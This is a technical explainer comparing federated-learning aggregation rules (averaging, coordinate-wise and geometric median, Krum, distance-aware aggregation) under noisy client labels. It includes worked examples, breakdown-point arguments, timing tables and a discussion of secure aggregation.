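# Averaging, Median, Geometric Median and Distance-Aware Aggregation in Federated Learning with Noisy Labels

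## Federated learning, wrong labels and the aggregation step

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the trained copy, but not the data, to a central server, which combines the copies into one global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the approach in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* with phones in mind, because typed text and photos are useful training material but are often too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre.

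Because the server never receives the clients' data, it cannot check the labels. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "cat" for a picture of a cat. Clients with many wrong labels train their copies of the model towards wrong answers, and the server has little information beyond those copies. The aggregation rule, the formula for combining the copies, is one of the few places where the server can limit the damage.

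### One training round

Training runs in rounds of four steps, which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FNBench*, a benchmark of methods for federated learning with wrong labels, set out as follows. The server picks a set of clients $S_t$ and broadcasts the current global model $w_t$, a long list of numerical parameters. Each chosen client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and makes several passes over its own data. On each pass it computes the gradient, the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, and moves the parameters the other way. It then uploads the resulting local model $w_t^k$. Finally the server aggregates. In Federated Averaging (FedAvg), the standard algorithm, it takes a mean weighted by data size:

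$$w_{t+1} = \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k\, w_t^k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples that client $k$ holds, and the denominator is the total across the clients chosen for the round. A client with 600 of a round's 1,000 examples gets a weight of 0.6, regardless of how many of its labels are wrong.

The weights make sense because, if every client took a single gradient step on all its data, the formula would give exactly the same step as training on the pooled data. With many local steps, the two are no longer equal, and averaging works only because all clients start the round from the same point. McMahan and colleagues showed this with pairs of digit-recognition models, each trained on its own 600 images. Averaging two models gave a bad model when they had different random starting points, but when they shared a starting point, the average had a lower error on the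 full training set than either model alone.

### Where wrong labels come from, and how experiments imitate them

Jiang and colleagues list several sources of wrong labels. Some clients label automatically, by taking keywords from the web page around an image or by running an imperfect model. Others hire cheap annotators who lack expertise, which is a particular problem in medicine. Some have little incentive to label carefully, and a few may mislabel on purpose.

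Most experiments start from a dataset with trusted labels and corrupt some of them. A transition matrix describes the corruption. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ ends up with label $j$. The noise rate $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels. Under symmetric noise, the wrong labels spread evenly over the other $C-1$ classes, so $T_{ij} = \varepsilon/(C-1)$ for $i \neq j$. Under pairflip noise, also called asymmetric, all the wrong labels within a true class are the same. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, each wrong label goes to about 4.4% of a class's examples under symmetric noise, while under pairflip a single wrong label goes to 40% of them. Past 50%, pairflip leaves more of a class's examples with that wrong label than with the right one. In the mixed pattern of *FNBench*, half of the clients have symmetric noise and the other half have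 pairflip noise.

Real labeling errors also depend on the example, since a blurred truck is easier to mislabel than a sharp one. Researchers call this instance-dependent noise. *FedNoRo* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) simulates it by training a separate neural network on each client chosen for corruption. Examples are most likely to be mislabeled when that network gives their true label a low probability, and the wrong label is sampled from the network's predictions. Hard examples therefore get plausible wrong labels, and the kinds of errors vary between clients.

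The usual source of human label errors is CIFAR-N. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, with three workers per image. A single worker mislabelled about 18% of the images, and a majority vote of the three mislabelled 9%. *FNBench* uses the "worst" version, which takes a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one. Its error rate is 40.21%, more than twice that of a single worker. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one worker labelled each image, and 40.20% of the labels were wrong. In both sets, the errors cluster on similar classes, such as trucks and automobiles.

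Web-scraped labels come mostly from Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures from shopping sites with labels filtered from the surrounding text. About 39.5% of these labels are wrong. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in their review, *Federated learning with noisy labels*, that synthetic noise still dominates the benchmarks.

### Noise on every client or on some

Two experiments with the same overall share of wrong labels can distribute them very differently across clients. *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built on FedAvg, distinguishes globalized noise, where one corruption process covers the whole federation, from localized noise, where each client has its own noise rate and confuses only classes that it holds. For example, a dentist may mistake one dental disease for another but is unlikely to diagnose lung cancer. *FedRG* (2026) draws the same distinction.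 In *FedNoisy*, both kinds of noise affect every client by default. In *FNBench*, the noise rate rises linearly from zero at the first client to 40% or 80% at the last, so the clients do not divide naturally into clean and noisy groups.

Wu and colleagues instead corrupt a chosen share of clients, between 20% and 60%, and leave the others clean, so noisy clients need not be a minority. *FedSIR* (2026) tests federations of ten clients in which only three to five are clean.

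This matters because most robust rules place the global model near the bulk of the client models. If every client is noisy, there is no clean bulk. Even when noisy clients are a minority overall, they can outnumber clean ones in some rounds. If 30 of 100 clients are noisy and the server draws ten at random each round, as many experiments do, noisy clients make up more than half of the draw in about 4% of rounds.

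Clients may err in different directions, which partly limits the harm from wrong labels. Peng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Second Opinion for Every Label*, built a version of CIFAR-10 in which 9 of 20 clients each flip every class to a single wrong class of their own. Pooled over all clients, the most common wrong class received on average only 33% of a class's flipped labels. Averaging dilutes such client-specific errors but does less against confusions that most people share. A model that had never trained on the labels being tested still reproduced 13.0% of the human errors on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.9% of the synthetic ones.

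### From a wrong label to a deviating model

The simplest classifier, softmax regression, shows the mechanism exactly. It keeps one block of parameters per class and turns an example with features $a$ into a probability $p_k$ for each class $k$. For an example with label $b$, the gradient in block $k$ is

$$(p_k - \mathbf{1}\{b = k\})\,a,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{b=k\}$ equals 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. Changing the label from $i$ to $j$ adds $a$ to block $i$, subtracts $a$ from block $j$ and leaves the rest alone. The next step therefore lowers the score of the true class and raises that of the wrong one. Averaged over a client's data, the shift is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the longest feature vector. A wrong label can do only so much.

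Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, turn this into a general bound. They define $A$ as the largest distance between a noisy client's gradient and the average gradient of the clean clients. For softmax regression with non-negative features, they prove that $A$ is finite even if every label is wrong. They don't prove this for neural networks, but in their measurements $A$ stayed bounded throughout training.

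The shift can accumulate over several local passes, and neural networks eventually memorise the wrong labels they train on. When the labelling errors were human, Peng, Zeng and colleagues found that a model reproduced 64% of the wrong CIFAR-10 labels in its training data and 68% of those in CIFAR-100. The effect reaches the global model, which Liang and colleagues saw move further per round with 40% of labels wrong than with clean labels.

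### Why clean clients can look just as deviant

Clients also hold different kinds of data, a condition called heterogeneity or non-IID data (not independent and identically distributed). A client that has only pictures of sevens pushes the model towards answering "seven" for every picture, even though all its labels are correct.

Peng, Li and colleagues measure this deviation among clean clients by $\xi$, the largest distance between a clean client's gradient and the clean average. If each client holds a single class that no other client has, and features have similar magnitudes across clients, $\xi$ is of the same order as the bound on $A$. The two were close in their experiments with this split, which used ten clients on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A client's distance from the others is then nearly useless for detecting wrong labels.

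A cancer hospital sees many malignant cases, while most cases in the federation are healthy, so a model biased towards "healthy" makes large errors on the hospital's data and the hospital looks noisy. Wu and colleagues, who give this example, tested average error as a way to identify noisy clients on brain scans, with 30% of clients corrupted. It caught 95% of the noisy clients, but on average 43% of the clients it flagged were clean. Replacing each client's single average with a separate error for each class, with corrections for class imbalance, cut that share to about 1%.

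Two recipes for simulating heterogeneity recur in the experiments:

- In a shard partition, the experimenter sorts the data by class, cuts them into equal pieces and deals each client a few. McMahan and colleagues cut MNIST into 200 shards of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two, so most clients saw only two digits.
- In a Dirichlet partition, each client's class proportions are a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter $\alpha$ (some papers write $\beta$) sets how alike the clients are. Hsu, Qi and Brown used it in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019). A very large $\alpha$ gives all clients the same mix, and an $\alpha$ near zero gives each client a single class. Values between 0.1 and 2 are common.

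Wrong labels and heterogeneity together do much more harm than either alone. Liang and colleagues ran FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, with clean labels and with symmetric globalized noise at a rate of 40%:

| Partition | Accuracy, clean labels (%) | Accuracy, 40% wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same class mix everywhere | 90.8 | 65.1 |
| Three classes per client | 73.1 | 33.0 |
| Dirichlet, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 78.7 | 30.4 |

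The more harmful type of label noise depended on how classes were distributed across clients. When every client had the same mix of classes, accuracy was lower with pairflip noise (57.9%) than with symmetric noise (65.1%). When each client had three classes, symmetric noise was worse, with 33.0% accuracy against 44.1% for pairflip.

### Noisy clients are not Byzantine clients

Most robust aggregation rules were designed for a harsher problem than noisy labels, in which some clients are Byzantine. This term from distributed computing means that a client may send the server anything. Under plain averaging, a single Byzantine client with weight $p$ can make the global model equal to any chosen $v$ by sending $(v - r)/p$, where $r$ is the other clients' contribution to the weighted sum.

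A noisy client does not have this freedom. As Peng, Li and colleagues define it, any share of its labels may be wrong, but it follows the training protocol exactly. It may still be malicious, because the distinction depends on how a client can affect training rather than on its motive. Their example is users of an email system who mark spam as harmless to spoil the filter. These users can affect training only through their labels, and the bound $A$ still limits them.

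Jiang and colleagues suggest treating very noisy clients as Byzantine, which is a fair reason to test the robust rules on them. But this comparison exaggerates the danger from each noisy client and may understate how many there are, since Byzantine defences usually assume that few clients are bad.

### What to measure

Whether a robust rule is worth using depends on two quantities. The first is the remaining pull of the noisy clients, which is the distance between the rule's output and the average of the clean clients' models. For averaging with equal data sizes, the pull is the share of noisy clients times the distance between the mean noisy model and the mean clean one. Experimental papers usually report the resulting fall in test score and rarely the distance itself. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on brain scans, FedAvg's best score fell from 69.3% with no noisy clients to 60.5% with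 40% of them noisy.

The other quantity is the accuracy that a rule loses relative to averaging when no client is corrupted. This loss occurs because a rule that discounts outliers also discounts clean clients with rare data. Suppose five clean clients send the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5 for some parameter, and only the fifth has data from a certain class. The mean is 1, but the median is 0, so under the median the fifth client has no influence on that parameter.

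If an aggregation rule scores below averaging in a test with noisy clients, it may be because those clients still influence the result or because the rule discards useful information. Separating these causes requires a run without corrupted clients. The synthetic-noise tests in *FNBench* don't include one, since even in their mildest setting the noise rate ranges from 0 to 40%.

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model classifies correctly. Macro precision is the share of the model's predictions of a class that are correct, averaged over the classes. Macro recall is the share of a class's examples that the model classifies correctly, averaged the same way. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a model needs both to be high to score well. Balanced accuracy is another name for macro recall. It matters in medicine because, if 90% of patients are healthy, a two-class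 model that labels every patient "healthy" reaches 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

A model's score also depends on when it is measured, because the model may get worse late in training as it memorises wrong labels. In *FedNoRo*, with 60% of clients noisy at rates of 50 to 70%, FedAvg reached 54.8% in its best round but averaged 50.4% over the last ten rounds. Test sets treated as clean can also contain wrong labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong on average across ten standard datasets, though correcting them did not change the relative rankings of models on those benchmarks.

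## How each rule computes the global model

The rules in this section change only the last step of a training round, where the server combines the $K$ models it receives, $w_1, \dots, w_K$. They replace FedAvg's weighted mean with another formula. Some papers combine updates instead, where an update is the local model minus the global model it started from. The result is the same because all clients start from the same global model, and adding a vector to every input of one of these rules adds that vector to its output.

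A bigger difference is how much training happens between rounds. The median rule and Krum were designed for machines that send a single gradient per round, but a federated client usually sends a model after many local steps. The shifts caused by wrong labels and by unusual data can both build up over those steps.

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances to the client models. Because the distances are squared, a client's influence on the result grows in proportion to its distance. This is not true of the median, the geometric median or Krum. Distance-aware aggregation keeps this proportional influence but scales it down for suspect clients.

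### Coordinate-wise median

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define the coordinate-wise median one parameter at a time. If $w_{k,j}$ is the value of parameter $j$ in client $k$'s model, the global model's value is

$$w_j = \operatorname{median}(w_{1,j}, \dots, w_{K,j}).$$

To compute the median, the server sorts the $K$ values of each parameter and takes the middle one. If the number of clients is even, it averages the two middle values, which are the fifth and sixth smallest in a round of ten clients. An extreme value affects the result only by being above or below the middle, so raising it from 10 to 1,000 makes no difference.

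The trimmed mean, from the same paper, drops a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) points out that this is identical to the median with four clients and a quarter trimmed at each end.

The middle value of each parameter may come from a different client, so the combined model may not match any client's model or any mixture of them. Suppose three clients send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The mean is one third in every position, while the median is $(0,0,0)$. Each client changed one parameter from 0 to 1, and the median discards all three changes. This can happen when each client holds classes the others lack.

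The definition also does not weight clients by data size, so a client with 600 of a round's 1,000 examples counts as much as a client with ten.

### Geometric median

The geometric median treats each model as a single point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, built the standard federated version, RFA, which weights clients by data size:

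$$\hat z = \arg\min_z \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{n_k}{\sum_j n_j}.$$

The geometric median differs from the mean only in that the distances are not squared. Each client then pulls on $z$ with a constant force $\alpha_k$, however far away it is, and its position affects only the direction of the pull. The geometric median is the point where the pulls cancel.

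If one client holds 600 of the round's 1,000 examples, the data-weighted geometric median is exactly that client's model, even if all its labels are wrong. The client has a weight of 0.6, and the combined pull of the others is at most 0.4, which is too weak to move the median away from its model. Plain averaging would still give the other clients' models 40% of the weight.

There is no closed formula for the geometric median, so RFA approximates it with a smoothed version of an old algorithm by Weiszfeld. Setting the sum of the pulls to zero and solving for $z$ gives a weighted mean of the client models, but with weights that depend on $z$ itself. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two:

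1. Start from some point $z$, for instance the mean.
2. Give each client the weight $\beta_k = \alpha_k / \max(\nu, \lVert z - w_k \rVert)$.
3. Replace $z$ by the weighted mean $\sum_k \beta_k w_k / \sum_k \beta_k$, and go back to step 2.

Each pass therefore computes a weighted average in which a model gets less weight the further it is from the current estimate. The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero when $z$ equals a client's model. In effect, it also replaces the distance with a quadratic function within a radius $\nu$ of each model, which removes the sharp corner there and makes the algorithm easier to analyse.

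Writing $g(z)$ for the weighted sum of distances, Pillutla and colleagues prove that after $t$ passes

$$g(z^{(t)}) - g(z^*) \le \frac{2\lVert z^{(0)} - z^* \rVert^2}{\bar\nu\, t} + \frac{\nu}{2},$$

where $z^*$ is the exact geometric median and $\bar\nu$ is the smallest distance between any estimate so far and any client model, or $\nu$ if that is larger. The bound says little when an estimate passes very close to a client's model, since $\bar\nu$ is then tiny. In their measurements convergence was much faster than the bound suggests, with a good solution after three to five passes. Their experiments use three passes and $\nu = 10^{-6}$.

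Implementations differ in what they treat as one point. RFA applies the rule to the whole model, so each client has a single weight for all its parameters. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (Jiang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) runs the algorithm separately on each tensor, a block of parameters such as one layer's weights. The algorithm starts from the mean, makes at most ten passes and stops early once the estimate moves by less than $10^{-5}$. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the data weights, so all clients start with equal weight.

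When the geometric median is computed separately for each tensor, a client whose errors are mainly in the last layer loses weight only in that layer. The whole-model version reduces the client's influence in every layer, or hardly at all if the other layers dominate the distance. A geometric median computed separately for each parameter is the coordinate-wise median, because the point with the smallest sum of distances to a set of single numbers is their ordinary median. Two papers that report results for "the geometric median" may therefore have tested rather different rules.

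### Krum

Krum keeps one client's model and discards all the others. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, have the server assume in advance that at most $f$ of the $K$ clients are bad. For each client $i$, it finds the $K - f - 2$ other models closest to $w_i$ and adds up their squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2,$$

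where $N_i$ is the set of those nearest neighbours. The model with the lowest score becomes the global model. If several clients tie, the one with the smallest identifier wins.

Krum counts only the distances to a model's nearest neighbours in order to defend against collusion. If the score counted the distances to all clients, some attackers could send extreme models to pull the centre of the group away, and another could send a model at the new centre, which Krum would then select. Clients with bad labels don't coordinate like this, so this protection may be unnecessary against them.

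Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum requires $2f + 2 < K$. In a round of ten clients, $f can be at most 3, and each score then covers five neighbours. Jiang, Wen and colleagues use this setting, an assumed bad share of 30%, when they run Krum as a baseline. The score can be computed under the weaker condition $K - f - 2 \ge 1$, so the code will run in federations where the guarantee doesn't apply. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* warns against confusing the two conditions. With four clients and $f = 1$, each client has one neighbour to compare with, but the guarantee needs at least five clients.

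Krum keeps only one client's model, so in a round of ten equally large clients it discards nine tenths of the training work, most of it from clean clients. MultiKrum discards less because it averages several of the lowest-scoring models. According to Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, practitioners often prefer MultiKrum because it performs better, although nobody had proved it robust before their paper. Most comparisons on noisy labels use Krum, so their results do not show how MultiKrum would perform.

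### Distance-aware aggregation and its detection stage

Distance-aware aggregation (DaAgg) is the only one of these rules designed for wrong labels. It keeps the weighted mean but lowers the weights of clients that the server has already judged noisy, so it needs a detection stage first. Wu and colleagues built both for medical images, where some classes are much rarer than others. Detection works as follows:

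1. The federation trains with FedAvg for a warm-up period, 10 of 100 rounds on the brain scans and 20 of 300 on a set of skin images. During local training, each client adds the logarithm of its own class proportions to the model's class scores. This technique, called logit adjustment, keeps the model from simply favouring whichever classes the client has most of.
2. Each client runs the warm-up model on its own data and sends the server its average loss for each class. The loss is the error measure that training reduces, and it is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. Wrong labels stand out at this stage because the network has not yet memorised them.
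3. If a client has no examples of some class, the server fills the gap with the lowest loss that any client has for that class, on the grounds that an absent class contains no wrong labels. It then rescales each class so that the lowest loss becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which stops hard classes from dominating.
4. The server fits a two-component Gaussian mixture to the resulting loss vectors. This model describes the clients as draws from two bell-shaped clouds and estimates the centre and spread of each. The cloud with its centre closer to zero contains the clients judged clean, and the server flags the rest as noisy.

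With the full procedure on the brain scans, the server caught 99.7% of the noisy clients when 30% of clients were noisy. When 40% were noisy, it caught 90.2% and flagged no clean clients. These figures are averages over 10,000 random starts of the mixture fit. With 40% noisy, the split seems to have been exactly right in 88.8% of runs, which would mean that most noisy clients escaped detection in the other runs. A server that runs detection once may therefore catch nearly all the noisy clients or very few of them.

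The procedure is also likely to flag at least one client as noisy when all of them are clean, because the rescaling in step 3 stretches even small differences to the full range from 0 to 1 and the mixture always has two components. Wu and colleagues report no score for their method in a federation without noisy clients, so their tables don't show how much these false alarms would harm the global model.

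Once the server has a set $S_c$ of clients judged clean, DaAgg measures how far each model lies from the nearest of them:

$$d(i) = \min_{j \in S_c} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert, \qquad D(i) = \frac{d(i)}{\max_j d(j)}.$$

For a client judged clean, both are zero. The global model is then

$$w = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, e^{-D(i)}\, w_i}{\sum_i n_i\, e^{-D(i)}}.$$

Clients judged clean keep the same relative weights as in FedAvg, while the server multiplies a flagged client's weight by $e^{-D(i)}$. Wu and colleagues describe this factor as lying between 0 and 1, but $D$ is at most 1, so a flagged client keeps at least $e^{-1} \approx 37\%$ of its weight. If 40% of equally large clients are noisy and the server flags them all, they hold at least about 20% of the total weight.

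Dividing by the largest distance also means that the furthest flagged client always has $D = 1$, and therefore a factor of 0.37, however far off its model is. Distance determines how flagged clients rank against each other within a round, but it doesn't make the rule stricter in a round where all of them are further out. A flagged client's influence on the global model therefore still has no upper limit, unlike under the two medians.

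Failing to flag a noisy client is a more serious problem. The client keeps all its weight and joins the reference set $S_c$. Flagged clients with similar errors are then close to a supposedly clean model, so they can keep more of their weight too. A clean client flagged by mistake loses at most 63% of its weight under DaAgg, whereas it would lose all of it if the server excluded it.

DaAgg's formula needs at least one client judged clean in each round, because it measures distances from clean clients. If no clients in a round are flagged as noisy, all distances are zero and DaAgg presumably reduces to FedAvg. The original method combines DaAgg with a change in local training that makes noisy clients learn partly from the global model's predictions, so the method's overall score doesn't measure the effect of DaAgg alone.

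### A worked example with five clients

An example with two parameters and five equally large clients shows how the rules differ. Four clean clients send the updates $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, whose mean is $(0,0)$. The fifth, noisy client sends $(d,0)$. The table gives the distance between each rule's output and the clean mean, assuming that Krum's $f$ is 1 and that DaAgg's detection stage flags the noisy client.

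| Rule | $d=2$ | $d=10$ | $d=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.40 | 2.00 | 20.00 |
| DaAgg | 0.17 | 0.84 | 8.42 |
| Geometric median | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Averaging gives $d/5$. Under DaAgg the noisy client is the only one flagged, so $D = 1$ at every distance and the result is $0.37d/4.37$, or about $0.084d$. This is 58% less than averaging, but it also grows linearly with $d$. If detection fails, DaAgg's row is identical to averaging's.

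For the geometric median, the pulls from $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ cancel. The noisy client pulls to the right with a force of 1. At the point $(x,0)$, the clients at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ pull to the left with a combined force of $2x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, which equals 1 at $x = 1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. This solution does not depend on $d$, so the error is the same at all three distances.

A real server would stop after a few passes of the Weiszfeld algorithm. Starting from the mean, the estimate moves from 20 to 5.90, 1.62 and then 0.74 at $d = 100$, and from 2 to 0.81, 0.78 and then 0.75 at $d = 10$. In both cases, three passes remove most of the outlier's influence but leave the estimate somewhat short of the exact answer, because the algorithm gives a large weight to the nearby client at $(1,0)$.

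Krum scores each client by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, and picks the client with the lowest score. At $d = 10$ and $d = 100$, all four clean clients have a score of 4, so Krum picks the one with the smallest identifier. At $d = 2$, the noisy client is close enough to the clean client at $(1,0)$ to lower that client's score to 3, so Krum picks $(1,0)$. Krum never picks the noisy client here, but every clean client lies at a distance of 1 from the clean mean. Krum's whole error in this example comes from keeping only one model, and it would be the same with no noisy client.

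The median scores perfectly because the layout is symmetric. Two of the four clean clients have a first coordinate of exactly 0, and that value stays in the middle wherever the fifth client goes. If the whole layout is rotated by 45 degrees, the clean clients sit at $(\pm 0.71, \pm 0.71)$ and the noisy one at $(0.71d, 0.71d)$. The noisy client then makes $+0.71$ the middle value in each coordinate, so the median becomes $(0.71, 0.71)$, at a distance of 1 from the clean mean. All the other rows stay the same, because those rules depend only on distances between models, not on the direction of the axes. The geometric median would also change with rotation if it were applied to each parameter separately, scoring 0 in the original layout and 1 in the rotated one.

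At $d = 2$, averaging has a smaller error than the geometric median (0.40 versus 0.58). The two are equal at $d = 5/\sqrt{3} \approx 2.89$, and the geometric median is better beyond that. If detection works, DaAgg is better than the geometric median until $d$ reaches about 6.9. Wrong labels can shift a client's gradient only by a limited amount, so the left-hand column may well be closer to typical label noise than the right-hand one.

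The fifth client might instead be clean but have unusual data. The right answer at $d = 10$ would then be the mean of all five models, $(2,0)$, and averaging would have no error. The geometric median would be off by 1.42, the coordinate-wise median by 2, and Krum by between 1 and 3, depending on which of the tied clients has the smallest identifier. DaAgg would have no error if it didn't flag the client and would be off by 1.16 if it did. The server receives the same models in both cases, and only DaAgg uses other information, the losses from its detection stage, to tell the cases apart.

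### Computing cost

Averaging makes one pass over the $K$ models. The median orders $K$ values for every parameter, and each pass of the Weiszfeld algorithm computes $K$ distances and one weighted mean. The computation in each case grows roughly linearly with the number of clients. Krum compares every pair of models, and Blanchard and colleagues give its running time as $O(K^2(P + \log K))$ for a model with $P$ parameters.

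DaAgg also compares pairs of clients, but only pairs of one flagged client and one clean client. With 20 clients, 8 of them flagged, it computes 96 distances, while Krum computes 190. The detection stage adds almost no work on the server, which processes one short list of losses per client.

Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues (2024), in *FedSECA*, timed single aggregation steps for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters, on a processor with eight virtual cores and no graphics card. RFA made three passes. They timed the trimmed mean and not the median, but both rules have to order the values of each parameter. The times are in seconds:

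| Clients | Averaging | RFA | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 2.61 | 8.20 | 6.28 |
| 64 | 2.69 | 11.54 | 44.42 | 95.84 |
| 256 | 11.52 | 48.55 | 219.33 | 1,606.68 |

When the number of clients rose from 64 to 256, Krum's time grew almost 17-fold and RFA's about fourfold. Krum compares all pairs of client updates, which implies growth of about 16-fold. With 256 clients, it took nearly 27 minutes per round. The implementations were deliberately simple and optimised code would be faster, so the growth rates are more informative than the absolute times.

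The usual experiments on noisy labels involve only ten clients per round. Krum took 1.8 seconds with eight clients and 6.3 seconds with sixteen, so its running time is hardly a reason to avoid it at that scale. The running time grows quadratically with the number of clients, which matters for servers that combine hundreds of models at once.

### Which rules work when the server sees only sums

So far, the server has had access to every client's model. Many deployments avoid this because a model can leak information about the data it was trained on. In secure aggregation, clients mask their uploads so that the server can recover only the sum. For instance, each pair of clients can agree on a random vector that one adds to its upload and the other subtracts. Each upload then looks random, but the random vectors cancel in the sum.

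Averaging needs only the sum of the client models, so it works unchanged when the server sees nothing else. The median requires the individual values, since 0, 0, 3 and 1, 1, 1 have the same sum but medians of 0 and 1. Krum requires the distance between every pair of models, which neither client in the pair can compute alone. DaAgg has the same difficulty, because a flagged client would need the clean clients' models to find its nearest one. Its detection stage is less intrusive because clients send only their average loss on each class, although missing entries reveal which classes a client lacks.

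RFA avoids this problem because each client can compute its own Weiszfeld weight on its device. Once the server has broadcast the current estimate $z$, client $k$'s weight $\alpha_k/\max(\nu, \lVert z - w_k\rVert)$ depends only on $z$ and the client's own model and data size. The server then divides a secure sum of the weighted models by a secure sum of the weights to get the next estimate, without revealing any single model or weight.

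Each pass requires one secure average, so three passes use three times as much communication as FedAvg. The extra communication is needed only to keep the individual models private from the server. A server that already holds them can run all the passes by itself.

RFA relies on clients to report their weights honestly. A Byzantine client could claim a huge weight for a bad model. Pillutla and colleagues exclude this case, noting that no rule built only from secure averages can withstand it, but they do cover clients that have corrupted training data and follow the aggregation procedure faithfully. Noisy clients fit this description, so RFA is better suited to wrong labels than to the attacks that most robust rules target.

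The other rules are still possible. The median is the geometric median in one dimension, so clients could in principle run the same procedure with a separate weight for every parameter. This would require more communication, and the standard implementations sort the values instead. For Krum, *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes a protocol in which clients split their updates into coded shares and send them to one another. The server obtains the pairwise distances, picks a client and reconstructs only that client's update. For the distances alone, each client's communication grows with the square of the number of clients.

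Computing time can also become a problem. *PRoVeFL* (2026), a system that spreads private aggregation over several servers, supports Krum, but computing Krum's pairwise distances took much longer than simply checking the size of each update. The paper calls the delays prohibitive for large deployments.

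## What robust statistics proves about the rules

In the five-client example, averaging's error grew with the noisy client's distance, while the errors of Krum and the two medians stopped growing. The rules differ in this way because they have different breakdown points. In robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly bad data, a rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted inputs that can move its output arbitrarily far. Its efficiency reflects how much precision it loses when every input is clean.

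### Breakdown points

Averaging has a breakdown point of zero, which means one corrupted client can move the mean anywhere, however many clean clients there are. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) therefore replaces the mean of the clients' gradients with a geometric median.

Both medians have a breakdown point of one half. For the coordinate-wise median, this follows from sorting. If fewer than half the values of a parameter come from corrupted clients, the middle value lies between the smallest and largest clean values, so corrupted clients can shift the median only within that range.

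The argument for the geometric median compares two points, the mean of the clean models and the geometric median of all $K$ models. Let $D$ be the distance between them, $f$ the number of corrupted clients and $r_i$ the distance of clean model $i$ from the clean mean. Going from the clean mean to the geometric median brings each corrupted model closer by at most $D$, and takes clean model $i$ further away by at least $D - 2r_i$. The geometric median has the smallest total distance, so the total cannot have risen:

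$$(K-f)D - 2\sum_{i\ \text{clean}} r_i - fD \le 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D \le \frac{2(K-f)}{K-2f}\,\bar r,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the $r_i$. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, use this argument, and Chen and colleagues have the same factor in a similar bound. It is 2.25 with 10% of clients corrupted, 3.5 with 30% and 11 with 45%. At one half the denominator is zero and the guarantee disappears. No rule can promise more, because if five models equal 0 and five equal 1, either group could be the clean one.

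Two details of RFA weaken this guarantee. It weights clients by data size, so the limit is half of the total data rather than half of the clients. It also stops after a few passes, before reaching the exact median. If it starts from the mean in the five-client example, a very distant client at $d$ still moves the result by about $d/257$ after three passes, a small but unbounded shift. Chen and colleagues handle approximate medians by first discarding gradients above a certain length. Wrong labels are unlikely to produce models far enough away for the early stop to matter.

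Krum's condition, $K > 2f+2$, allows three bad clients out of ten and 48 out of 100, so its guarantee covers close to half the clients only in large rounds. A bad client's score includes $K-f-2$ neighbours, of which at most $f-1$ can be other bad models. The condition therefore ensures that at least two neighbours are clean, so a bad model far from all clean ones gets a very large score. Setting $f$ too high removes this protection. With ten clients and $f = 6$, each score includes only two neighbours, so three identical bad models would each score zero and Krum would select one of them.

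DaAgg also has a breakdown point of zero, because the furthest flagged client always keeps $e^{-1}$ of its weight. If the server flags only one of $K$ equally large clients, that client's share of the global model is

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{K-1+e^{-1}},$$

which is 3.9% for ten clients, compared with 10% under averaging. However far the client's model moves, the global model moves by 3.9% of that distance. With a weight of $e^{-d/s}$ for some fixed scale $s$ instead, the product of weight and distance would never exceed $s/e$, and a very distant flagged client would have almost no influence.

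Even that change would not help against a client that the server fails to flag. Clients report the losses used for detection, so a Byzantine client could report low losses, pass as clean and then send any model at full weight. DaAgg's protection therefore depends on correct detection and on the deviations of noisy clients being bounded. A breakdown point of zero is a much less serious defect against noisy clients than against attackers.

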